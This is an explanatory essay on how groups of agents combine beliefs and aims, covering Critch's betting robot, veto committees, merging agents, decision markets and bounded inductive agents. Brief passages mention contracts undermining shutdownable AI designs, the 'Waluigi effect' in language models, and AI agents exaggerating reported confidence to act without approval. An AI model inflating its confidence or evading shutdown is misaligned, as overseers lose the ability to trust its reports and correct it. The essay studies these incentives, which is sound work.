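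Jeffrey's view still restricts how people change their minds. A person shouldn't expect her probability for A to rise or fall on average, or expect her updates to depart from Bayes' rule in any particular direction. Her beliefs must also settle down eventually, which Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee when the prior is wrong. Suppose a coin lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on, with each run five times as long as the last. Someone who treats the tosses as independent and starts with every bias equally likely will see her estimate of the bias swing between about 17% and 83% forever. She could add this pattern to her prior, but then a critic could look for another sequence that defeats it, and Demski isn't sure which of them would win. The logical induction criterion requires prices to settle without anyone having to find the right pattern.

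Critch's theorem does not cover a principal who changes her mind by thinking. Suppose Alice and Bob bet on whether a large number is prime, and after an hour of arithmetic Alice's probability falls from 90% to 20%. The robot has observed nothing, so it keeps judging her prospects by her original prior. Strictly speaking, two coherent principals could not have made this bet, because their priors would already assign the right answer probability 1.

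### The joint policy as one agent

The robot's policy is the best one for a single decision problem, the one with the hidden coin, so an observer could describe the robot as one rational agent, though an unusual one. With equal weights, its best choice if it can't see the cake is an even split, with a weighted score of 20. If it can see the colour, it can carry out the bet and score 27. It would therefore give up as much as 7 units to learn a colour that neither Alice nor Bob cares about. An observer might infer that the robot treats redness as evidence that Alice's wishes are the right ones to serve.

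Critch points out that facts and aims become linked in this way even if both principals keep them entirely separate and never change what they want. He relates this link to the common feeling that people can answer moral questions by observing the world. The cake example shows how that feeling could be misleading, since the cake's colour is not evidence of whose wishes matter and affects the robot's aims only because Alice and Bob agreed to bet on it.

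The robot's choices don't show whether its beliefs or its aims have changed. After a red cake, it acts like an agent that gives "Alice" a probability of 0.9 and "Bob" 0.1, but also like one that still thinks the two equally likely and now counts Alice's utility nine times as much as before. Both agents would rank all possible actions in the same order.

### Committees with vetoes

A group can also be safe from exploitation without having a utility function. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth describes a committee that changes its pizza only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. They won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, but they would accept a pizza with both. No one can lead them through a series of trades back to the pizza they started with and charge them for each trade, because a member who ended up worse off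 would have vetoed one of the trades.

Economists call preferences incomplete when they don't rank every pair of options. Wentworth argues that a committee whose members each have a veto can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. Markets have the same structure, because their behaviour depends on how wealth is divided, and traders won't redistribute it among themselves for nothing. A reader of *Why Subagents?* objected that the incompleteness comes entirely from the unanimity rule. The same committee would have complete preferences if it ranked options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

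Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the members would do better to sign away some of their vetoes. In their example, the members are Wentworth and Lorell themselves, and the table gives the utility each gets from each topping.

| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
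| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose John and David are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade and David vetoes the second, so John expects a utility of 1.5 and David expects 2. If both agree beforehand to give up these vetoes, John expects 2 and David expects 2.5, because they still have a one-half chance of ending up with anchovy but otherwise get pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom.

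If the first situation has a probability of only 1/4, giving up both vetoes would lower David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 1/3, David's expected utility rises from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5. As expected from Harsanyi's theorem, this contract maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights of 2/3 for David and 1/3 for John. Anchovy and pepperoni tie at those weights, so the contract can choose between them at random.

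The argument needs one option that the group can't rank against either of two others, even though it prefers one of those two to the other. In the example, this option is anchovy, which the committee can't rank against mushroom or pepperoni. The committee from 2019 has no such option, and a utility function that ranks pepperoni and mushroom equally would fit its choices. But if someone also offers it a pepperoni pizza plus a cent, the committee prefers this to plain pepperoni and may still refuse to swap mushroom for either, which would make mushroom such an option.

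Elliott Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that people could shut down, and Wentworth and Lorell conclude that contracts like theirs would threaten such designs. But a single agent doesn't have to complete its preferences to get the same gain. It could compare whole plans in advance and reject one that leads to mushroom when another leads to pepperoni, without forming a preference between mushroom and anchovy.

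Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument assumes the members agree on which trades are likely. If the members disagree, the contract may need to include bets. Critch's theorem describes such a contract, but the result isn't the kind of single agent Wentworth and Lorell predict, because the robot's preference about who gets the cake depends on the cake's colour.

### When agents gain by merging

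In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) ask when agents would benefit from joining a larger one. They represent each agent by a probability distribution over outcomes that describes both what it predicts and what it tries to bring about. An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The merged agent's distribution is a geometric average of the members' distributions. A member benefits if its expected welfare is higher under the merged distribution than under its own.

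With three outcomes, merging two agents can raise the expected welfare of both. Suppose one agent assigns the outcomes probabilities of 70%, 29.9% and 0.1%, and the other assigns 70%, 0.1% and 29.9%. With equal weights, the merged distribution is about 95.3%, 2.4% and 2.4%. Each member's expected welfare rises from −0.62 to −0.53 because the merged agent puts more probability on the outcome they both favour.

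With two outcomes, at least one member always loses. A member that favours "yes" gains only if the merged probability of "yes" is higher than its own, but the merged probability always lies between the members' probabilities. If two members give "yes" 90% and 60%, the merged probability is about 79%, so the first loses and the second gains. If they favour opposite answers, both lose.

Ordinary averaging can't benefit everyone either, however many outcomes there are. The weighted sum of the members' gains is the negative of a weighted sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences between their probability distributions, so it is negative unless they all agree. In the example with three outcomes, an ordinary average would lower each member's welfare to −1.47.

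An agent can gain from joining a group while its own parts lose. The first agent in that example is itself an equal-weight merger of two parts, one that gives the first outcome a 99% probability and another that gives the second outcome 94%. When the agent joins the larger group, its welfare rises by 0.09, but its parts' welfare falls by about 0.3 and 2.7. Lee and colleagues prove that such cases exist and that, for some sets of agents, no choice of weights benefits them all.

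These results depend on treating a distribution as a set of aims. Each member expects the merged distribution to forecast worse than its own. The first agent, for example, expects a log loss of 0.62 from its own distribution and 1.16 from the merged one. Merging also isn't Pareto optimal by the members' own measure of welfare, because both would do better if the first outcome were certain. Critch's principals keep beliefs and aims separate, so their agreement can be Pareto optimal without making anyone overconfident.

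Lee and colleagues apply their model to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to elicit the opposite behaviour. They prove that if training gives more weight to a helpful component while barely changing the model's overall behaviour, the training must also take weight from similar components or give more to an opposed one. They caution that the theorem doesn't identify such components in any real model.

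### Beliefs without preferences

A logical inductor's prices become coherent in the limit, but they don't define any preferences. A price of $0.90 for "the cake is red" is as useful to Bob as to Alice, and it doesn't determine which of them should get the cake. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm doesn't make decisions, even about which questions to work on next. It may use most of its computing time on sentences that nobody needs to know about.

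## Can an ensemble of bettors choose actions?

A logical inductor doesn't make decisions, but an agent could use its prices to make them. The agent could look up the expected payoff of each action, given that it takes that action, and choose the highest. But it takes only one action at a time, so it never learns whether the estimates for the others were right.

### Bets that never settle

Suppose a robot opens one of two boxes every day. The left box always holds $0.50 and the right box always holds $1, but the robot must choose using only market prices. A contract on a box pays whatever the box holds if the robot opens it. If the robot opens the other box, the buyer gets her money back. The robot opens the box whose contract costs more.

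The left contract costs $0.50, which is correct. Bob, who has $900, wrongly thinks the right box is nearly empty, and he sells contracts on it at $0.10. Alice knows better but has only $10, so she buys 100 contracts, which isn't enough to move the price. The robot opens the left box, Alice gets her $10 back, and this can repeat every day forever.

In an ordinary market, Bob would lose $90 that day and soon run out of money. Here he loses nothing, because his mistake keeps the robot away from the box that would expose it. To correct him, Alice needs a little over $100, enough to buy all 1,000 contracts that Bob can cover and bid the price above $0.50.

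The logical induction criterion doesn't rule out such prices, since Alice's net worth never grows. Budgets don't help either, because Bob spends nothing. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, credit Garrabrant with pointing out in 2017 that this kind of problem defeats an agent that simply maximises expected utility using a logical inductor's prices.

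### Acting at random

The robot can break the deadlock by sometimes ignoring the prices. If it opens the box with the lower price on a random 1% of days, the first such day comes after about 100 days on average. Alice's 100 contracts then pay $100, and Bob loses $90. The next day she can afford every contract he can still cover, so he can no longer hold the price down, and the robot starts opening the right box.

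The delay costs the robot about $50. After that, exploring costs half a cent a day on average, because the robot still opens the left box 1% of the time in case the prices become wrong again. Exploring is this cheap only because the worse box still holds $0.50. If opening one of the boxes would wreck the robot, then at this rate of exploring it would have a 63% chance of being wrecked within 100 days.

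### When a forecast changes the decision

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed what he called decision markets, which use conditional bets to advise real decisions. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time if hired, and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%.

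Suppose the manager pays her $1,000 times the amount by which she reduces the Brier penalty of the forecast for the developer he hires. If she is honest, he hires B, and she earns nothing because she had nothing to add about B. If she also claims that B's chance is only 65%, he hires A, and she expects to earn $10. Because B isn't hired, nobody will find out that her claim about B was false.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can keep the experts in a decision market honest if the manager always picks the option that looks best. As *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) explains, they also showed that in some decision markets a fully informed trader with no stake in the outcome of the decision can gain by causing a bad decision.

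Chen and colleagues solve this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing each payment by the chosen option's probability. Suppose the manager has a 0.9 probability of hiring the developer with the better forecast and a 0.1 probability of hiring the other.

| Expert's report on B | Expected payment if he hires A | Expected payment if he hires B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | $100, with probability 0.1 | $0, with probability 0.9 | $10 |
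| 65% (false) | $11.11, with probability 0.9 | −$225, with probability 0.1 | −$12.50 |

Dividing by the probability keeps the expert from profiting by influencing the decision. She expects the same $10 for her information about A however likely he is to hire A, and she now expects to lose money by lying about B.

Chen and colleagues also prove that no payment rule gives experts a strict incentive to be honest unless every option has some chance of being chosen. If A has no chance of being hired, two experts who disagree only about A expect the same payment from any report, so no rule can make each of them strictly prefer reporting her own opinion to reporting the other's.

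The less the manager explores, the larger the payments can be. If the experts move A's forecast from 60% to 0%, and the manager hires A anyway and A finishes late, then the basic payment is $360. This is divided by the chance of hiring A, so the payment is $3,600 if that chance was 10% and $36,000 if it was 1%. A manager with a budget of $7,200 for this payment must give A at least a 5% chance.

He must also be willing to hire the developer he thinks is worse if the random draw selects that developer. Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe his promise to do this. Their guarantee of honesty covers only one forecast at a time, so an expert who bets repeatedly may still mislead others early on and profit from their mistakes later.

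Their scheme pays traders for the probabilities they report, whereas in most markets people trade contracts. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) designed a version that uses contracts and gives traders the same expected payoffs, though the spread of actual payoffs may differ.

### Information that arrives before the decision

Conditional prices can mislead even when every trader is well informed about the odds. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight gives an example with two coins in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a critique of futarchy, Hanson's name for governing by decision markets. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). The organisers will flip whichever coin has the more expensive contract, pay $1 for heads, and cancel the bets on the other coin.

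A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for B if they might learn before the market closes which way it always lands. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back. If it always lands heads, they will collect $1.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson quotes the result of an experiment by Bolton Bailey, who ran this market and revealed the truth about B a day before the market closed. Until then, traders priced B far above A. The final prices were accurate, but they might not be in a variation Dynomight suggested, where each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organisers reveal the truth about B.

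Each event is equally likely to come first. If the market closes first, the organisers flip B as long as its contract costs more than A's. If the truth comes out first, they flip B only if it always lands heads. A contract on B therefore goes ahead with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795 and pays $1 with probability 0.59, so it is worth 0.59/0.795, or about $0.74. Even if B had only a 45% chance of always landing heads, its contract would be worth about $0.62, and the organisers might flip B instead of A.

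Hanson accepts that these prices are biased but thinks decision makers can avoid the problem. The bias arises only when information comes out after traders set the prices and before anyone acts on them. He recommends letting insiders trade and announcing the moment of decision just beforehand. When the timing is uncertain, he would hold a market before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he also suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise approve, because cancelling a good change usually does less harm than imposing a bad one.

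These precautions work better for the coins than for the boxes. With the boxes, Bob's price is wrong and stays wrong, even though no news arrives between his offer and the robot's choice. Only a richer opponent or a random choice can correct it.

### Promises in place of prices

According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Oesterheld and Conitzer found in 2020 that when an expert's report determines the decision, she can be induced to report truthfully only the expected utility of the action she recommends. The theory they developed with Demski needs only that forecast.

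In each round, an agent faces a finite set of options, picks one, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't specify what reward the other options would have given. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the promised reward is higher than the agent's own estimate.

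Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

- No overestimation: the average of (estimate − reward) over the first T rounds has no positive limit. For every margin ε, it is eventually below ε for good.
- Coverage: for every hypothesis in a given class, either the agent rejects it only finitely many times, or the agent has tested it and found it wanting. A test is a round in which the agent takes the option that the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of (reward − promise) over its tests, and this must fall without limit as the rejections continue.

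Together, these conditions solve the problem of the boxes. Suppose an agent always opens the left box and estimates $0.50, so it never overestimates, and the class includes a hypothesis that recommends the right box and promises $0.90. The agent rejects this hypothesis every day, so it must keep testing it. Each test raises the hypothesis's record by $0.10, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it. From some day on, the agent's estimate must be at least $0.90. Because it cannot overestimate, it must also earn at least $0.90 on average, which requires opening the right box at least 80% of the time. If the class also includes hypotheses that promise $0.99, $0.999 and so on, the share of days on which the agent opens the right box approaches 100%.

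A hypothesis can gain control here only by promising more than the other hypotheses, so a claim that the right box is empty has no effect. Bob, by contrast, could keep the robot away from that box by selling.

### An auction for control

Oesterheld and colleagues' algorithm holds an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or all its wealth, whichever is less. The agent takes the option the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

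Every hypothesis starts with nothing and receives a small allowance each round. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) dollars in round n. Suppose there is now also a middle box, which is always empty, and there are three hypotheses:

1. Open the left box, with a promise of $0.50.
2. Open the middle box, with a promise of $1.
3. Open the right box, with a promise of $0.90.

All bids are zero in the first round, so we give the tie to hypothesis 1.

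| Rounds | Winning hypothesis | Winning bid | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (left) | $0 | $0.50 |
| 2–4 | 1 (left) | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 5 | 2 (middle) | $0.52 | $0 |
| 6–33 | 1 (left) | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 34 | 2 (middle) | $0.50 | $0 |
| 35–51 | 1 (left) | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 52 | 3 (right) | $0.50 | $1 |
| 53–1,226 | 3 (right) | $0.90 | $1 |
| 1,227 | 2 (middle) | $0.90 | $0 |

Each time Hypothesis 2 wins, it loses its whole bid and has to save up its allowance again. Its next win comes at about round 44,900. The agent therefore keeps exploring, but less and less often, and it doesn't need to choose at random.

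A short proof shows that the agent doesn't overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so wealth never falls below zero. Total wealth equals all the allowances plus all the rewards minus all the winning bids, so the winning bids can exceed the rewards by at most the total of the allowances. The allowances shrink fast enough that this total, divided by the number of rounds, approaches zero.

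To prove coverage, suppose the agent keeps rejecting some hypothesis. In each round where this happens, the hypothesis must have less wealth than it promised, or it would have outbid the winner, so its wealth is below $1. But its total allowance grows without limit, so it must have lost that money in the rounds it won, and its record falls without limit.

The allowance also determines how long it takes before a good recommendation is followed. If hypothesis 10, rather than hypothesis 3, had recommended the right box, its allowance would have needed about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to exceed $0.50. Changing the formula to 1/(√n × i²) shortens this to about 660 rounds and still satisfies the proof, but it loosens the limit on overestimation. After a million rounds, the average excess of estimates over rewards could be as much as $0.003, compared with $0.00002 under the slower formula.

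Each round takes much less computation than a logical inductor's, because finding the highest bid is much easier than searching for prices. If every hypothesis has a time limit that grows like g(t), the agent needs g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. Except in trivial cases, g(t) alone isn't enough, because a hypothesis could then predict the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise $1. The agent would keep rejecting that hypothesis without ever testing it.

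### What such an agent learns

The main guarantee is that if an efficient rule can pick an option in each round with a reward of at least L_t, then in the limit the agent's average reward is at least the average of L_t. A hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts a reward of at least L_t is always correct, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. Therefore, if the agent can always decline a deal, nobody can drain its money through a series of bad deals in the long run.

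The same holds for lotteries. Suppose one option pays $1 if a remote binary digit of pi is 1 and nothing if it is 0, and another pays $0.60 for certain. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would calculate the digit. If no rule that runs within the agent's resources can predict such digits better than chance, an agent that meets the criterion learns to take the $0.60, but learns to bet on the digit if the certain payment is only $0.40.

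The agent can also handle an offer that depends on its own choice. Suppose it can take $0.50, or a box that holds $1 only if its program chooses the $0.50. An agent that knew every logical fact and always chose the better option would face a contradiction, because it would know its own choice and so want to make the other one. An agent that meets the criterion learns from its rewards that the box is empty whenever the agent takes it, and almost always takes the $0.50.

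Many theories of learning instead require low regret, meaning a small gap between what the agent earned and what the best option would have paid. In this example, an agent that takes the $0.50 has a regret of $0.50 every time, because the box would have held $1. The agent can keep its regret low here only by choosing at random in a way that nobody can predict.

Oesterheld and colleagues think a theory of rationality shouldn't require low regret, partly because low regret can mean low rewards. In one of their examples, the payoffs depend on the probability p that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more than that. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes option 2 has no regret but earns only 0.25. A deterministic agent that meets their criterion learns to take option 1.

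Each recommendation also needs a promised reward, because comparing average rewards alone can make a worse rule look better. Suppose an agent sometimes chooses between $0.10 and $0.40, and sometimes between $0.60 and $0.90. Rule 1 always takes the larger amount. Rule 2 takes the smallest amount above $0.50, or the larger amount if neither is above $0.50. If the agent tests Rule 1 only on the small offers and Rule 2 only on the large ones, Rule 1 averages $0.40 and Rule 2 averages $0.60. With promises, Rule 1 can promise $0.90 on the large offers, and the agent can't keep rejecting it unless a test shows that it earns less than it promised.

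### Two agents in a game

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when two such agents play each other, each eventually averages at least the payoff it could guarantee itself by always playing one fixed move. The criterion rules out little else, because for any pattern of play that gives both agents more than this minimum, there are two agents that meet the criterion and whose play settles arbitrarily close to that pattern.

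In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. A player who defects is guaranteed at least 1/3. Two agents can still cooperate in 96% of rounds, each estimating its reward at 1/2. In the other 4%, they take turns testing hypotheses that promise more than 1/2. While one agent tests, the other defects, so a hypothesis that recommends defection earns only 1/3 and one that recommends cooperation earns 0. Both rewards are less than promised, so the agents may keep rejecting these hypotheses. Each agent averages about 0.66, well above its estimate.

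This differs from the usual explanation of cooperation in repeated games, in which players cooperate to avoid later punishment, because these agents care only about the current round. Regret-based learning methods always end in defection in this setting.

But the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. The proof uses two agents that are designed together and whose tests are coordinated, and agents designed separately may settle on something else. The theorem also allows outcomes close to a pattern in which both agents cooperate in 60% of rounds and Bob's agent alone defects in the other 40%, which gives Alice's agent 0.4 on average and Bob's 0.8.

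### Power over the outcome

A bettor who can only predict makes money by being more accurate than the price, but one who can influence decisions has other ways to profit. The manager's expert made money by choosing which of her forecasts would count, and Bob avoided losing money by preventing a test. *Carroll Mechanisms* notes that forecasts can change events even when no one has promised to follow them, as when voters react to election predictions.

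*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* finds the same conflict in AI agents that report their confidence and may act without approval only if it is high enough. Scoring the reports for accuracy rewards honesty, but an agent that also gains from acting has a reason to exaggerate.

In the auction, a hypothesis must pay for its influence, so Hypothesis 2 could open the empty box only by giving up its savings. No hypothesis can profit by betting on a low reward.

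However, a hypothesis with a good record can build up enough wealth to cause many bad choices later. By round 1,226, hypothesis 3 has about $119 from earning $1 on bids of $0.90. If its rule then switched to opening the middle box and promising $1, it could win more than 100 rounds in a row and deliver nothing. The criterion permits this because it constrains only long-run averages. A rival that promised $0.99 for the right box would make this accumulation much slower, because hypothesis 3 would have to promise at least $0.99 to keep winning and would gain at most a cent a round.

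### Plans that nobody has tested

The criterion requires an agent to maximise its reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds. Suppose the robot could spend a day on repairs that earned nothing but doubled the contents of every box from then on. A hypothesis that recommended the repairs could truthfully promise only $0 for that day, so it would lose the auction to one that recommended the left box. Oesterheld and colleagues chose this restriction deliberately and suggest that auctions covering several decisions at once might relax it.

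The robot could also treat a ten-year plan as a single option with one reward at the end. But the guarantees depend on testing hypotheses repeatedly, and a person or company choosing a ten-year plan may get only one attempt. On that attempt, a hypothesis's promise is weak evidence of the plan's reward, and the hypothesis's bid depends mainly on its allowance and its record on other decisions.

Testing is dangerous if mistakes are permanent. The theory assumes that another round always follows and that rewards are never negative. In the example with three boxes, the agent opened the middle box in round 5 because a hypothesis with no track record had predicted a reward of $1. If opening that box had wrecked the robot, there would have been no round 6.

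An agent that meets the criterion may also have less coherent beliefs than a logical inductor, whose prices become coherent in the limit. It estimates only the reward of the option it takes, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could make its estimates coherent too. They conjecture that one could build such an agent from a logical inductor that sometimes acts at random. Either way, the agent learns from a single reward, so principals with different aims would first have to agree on what that reward should measure.
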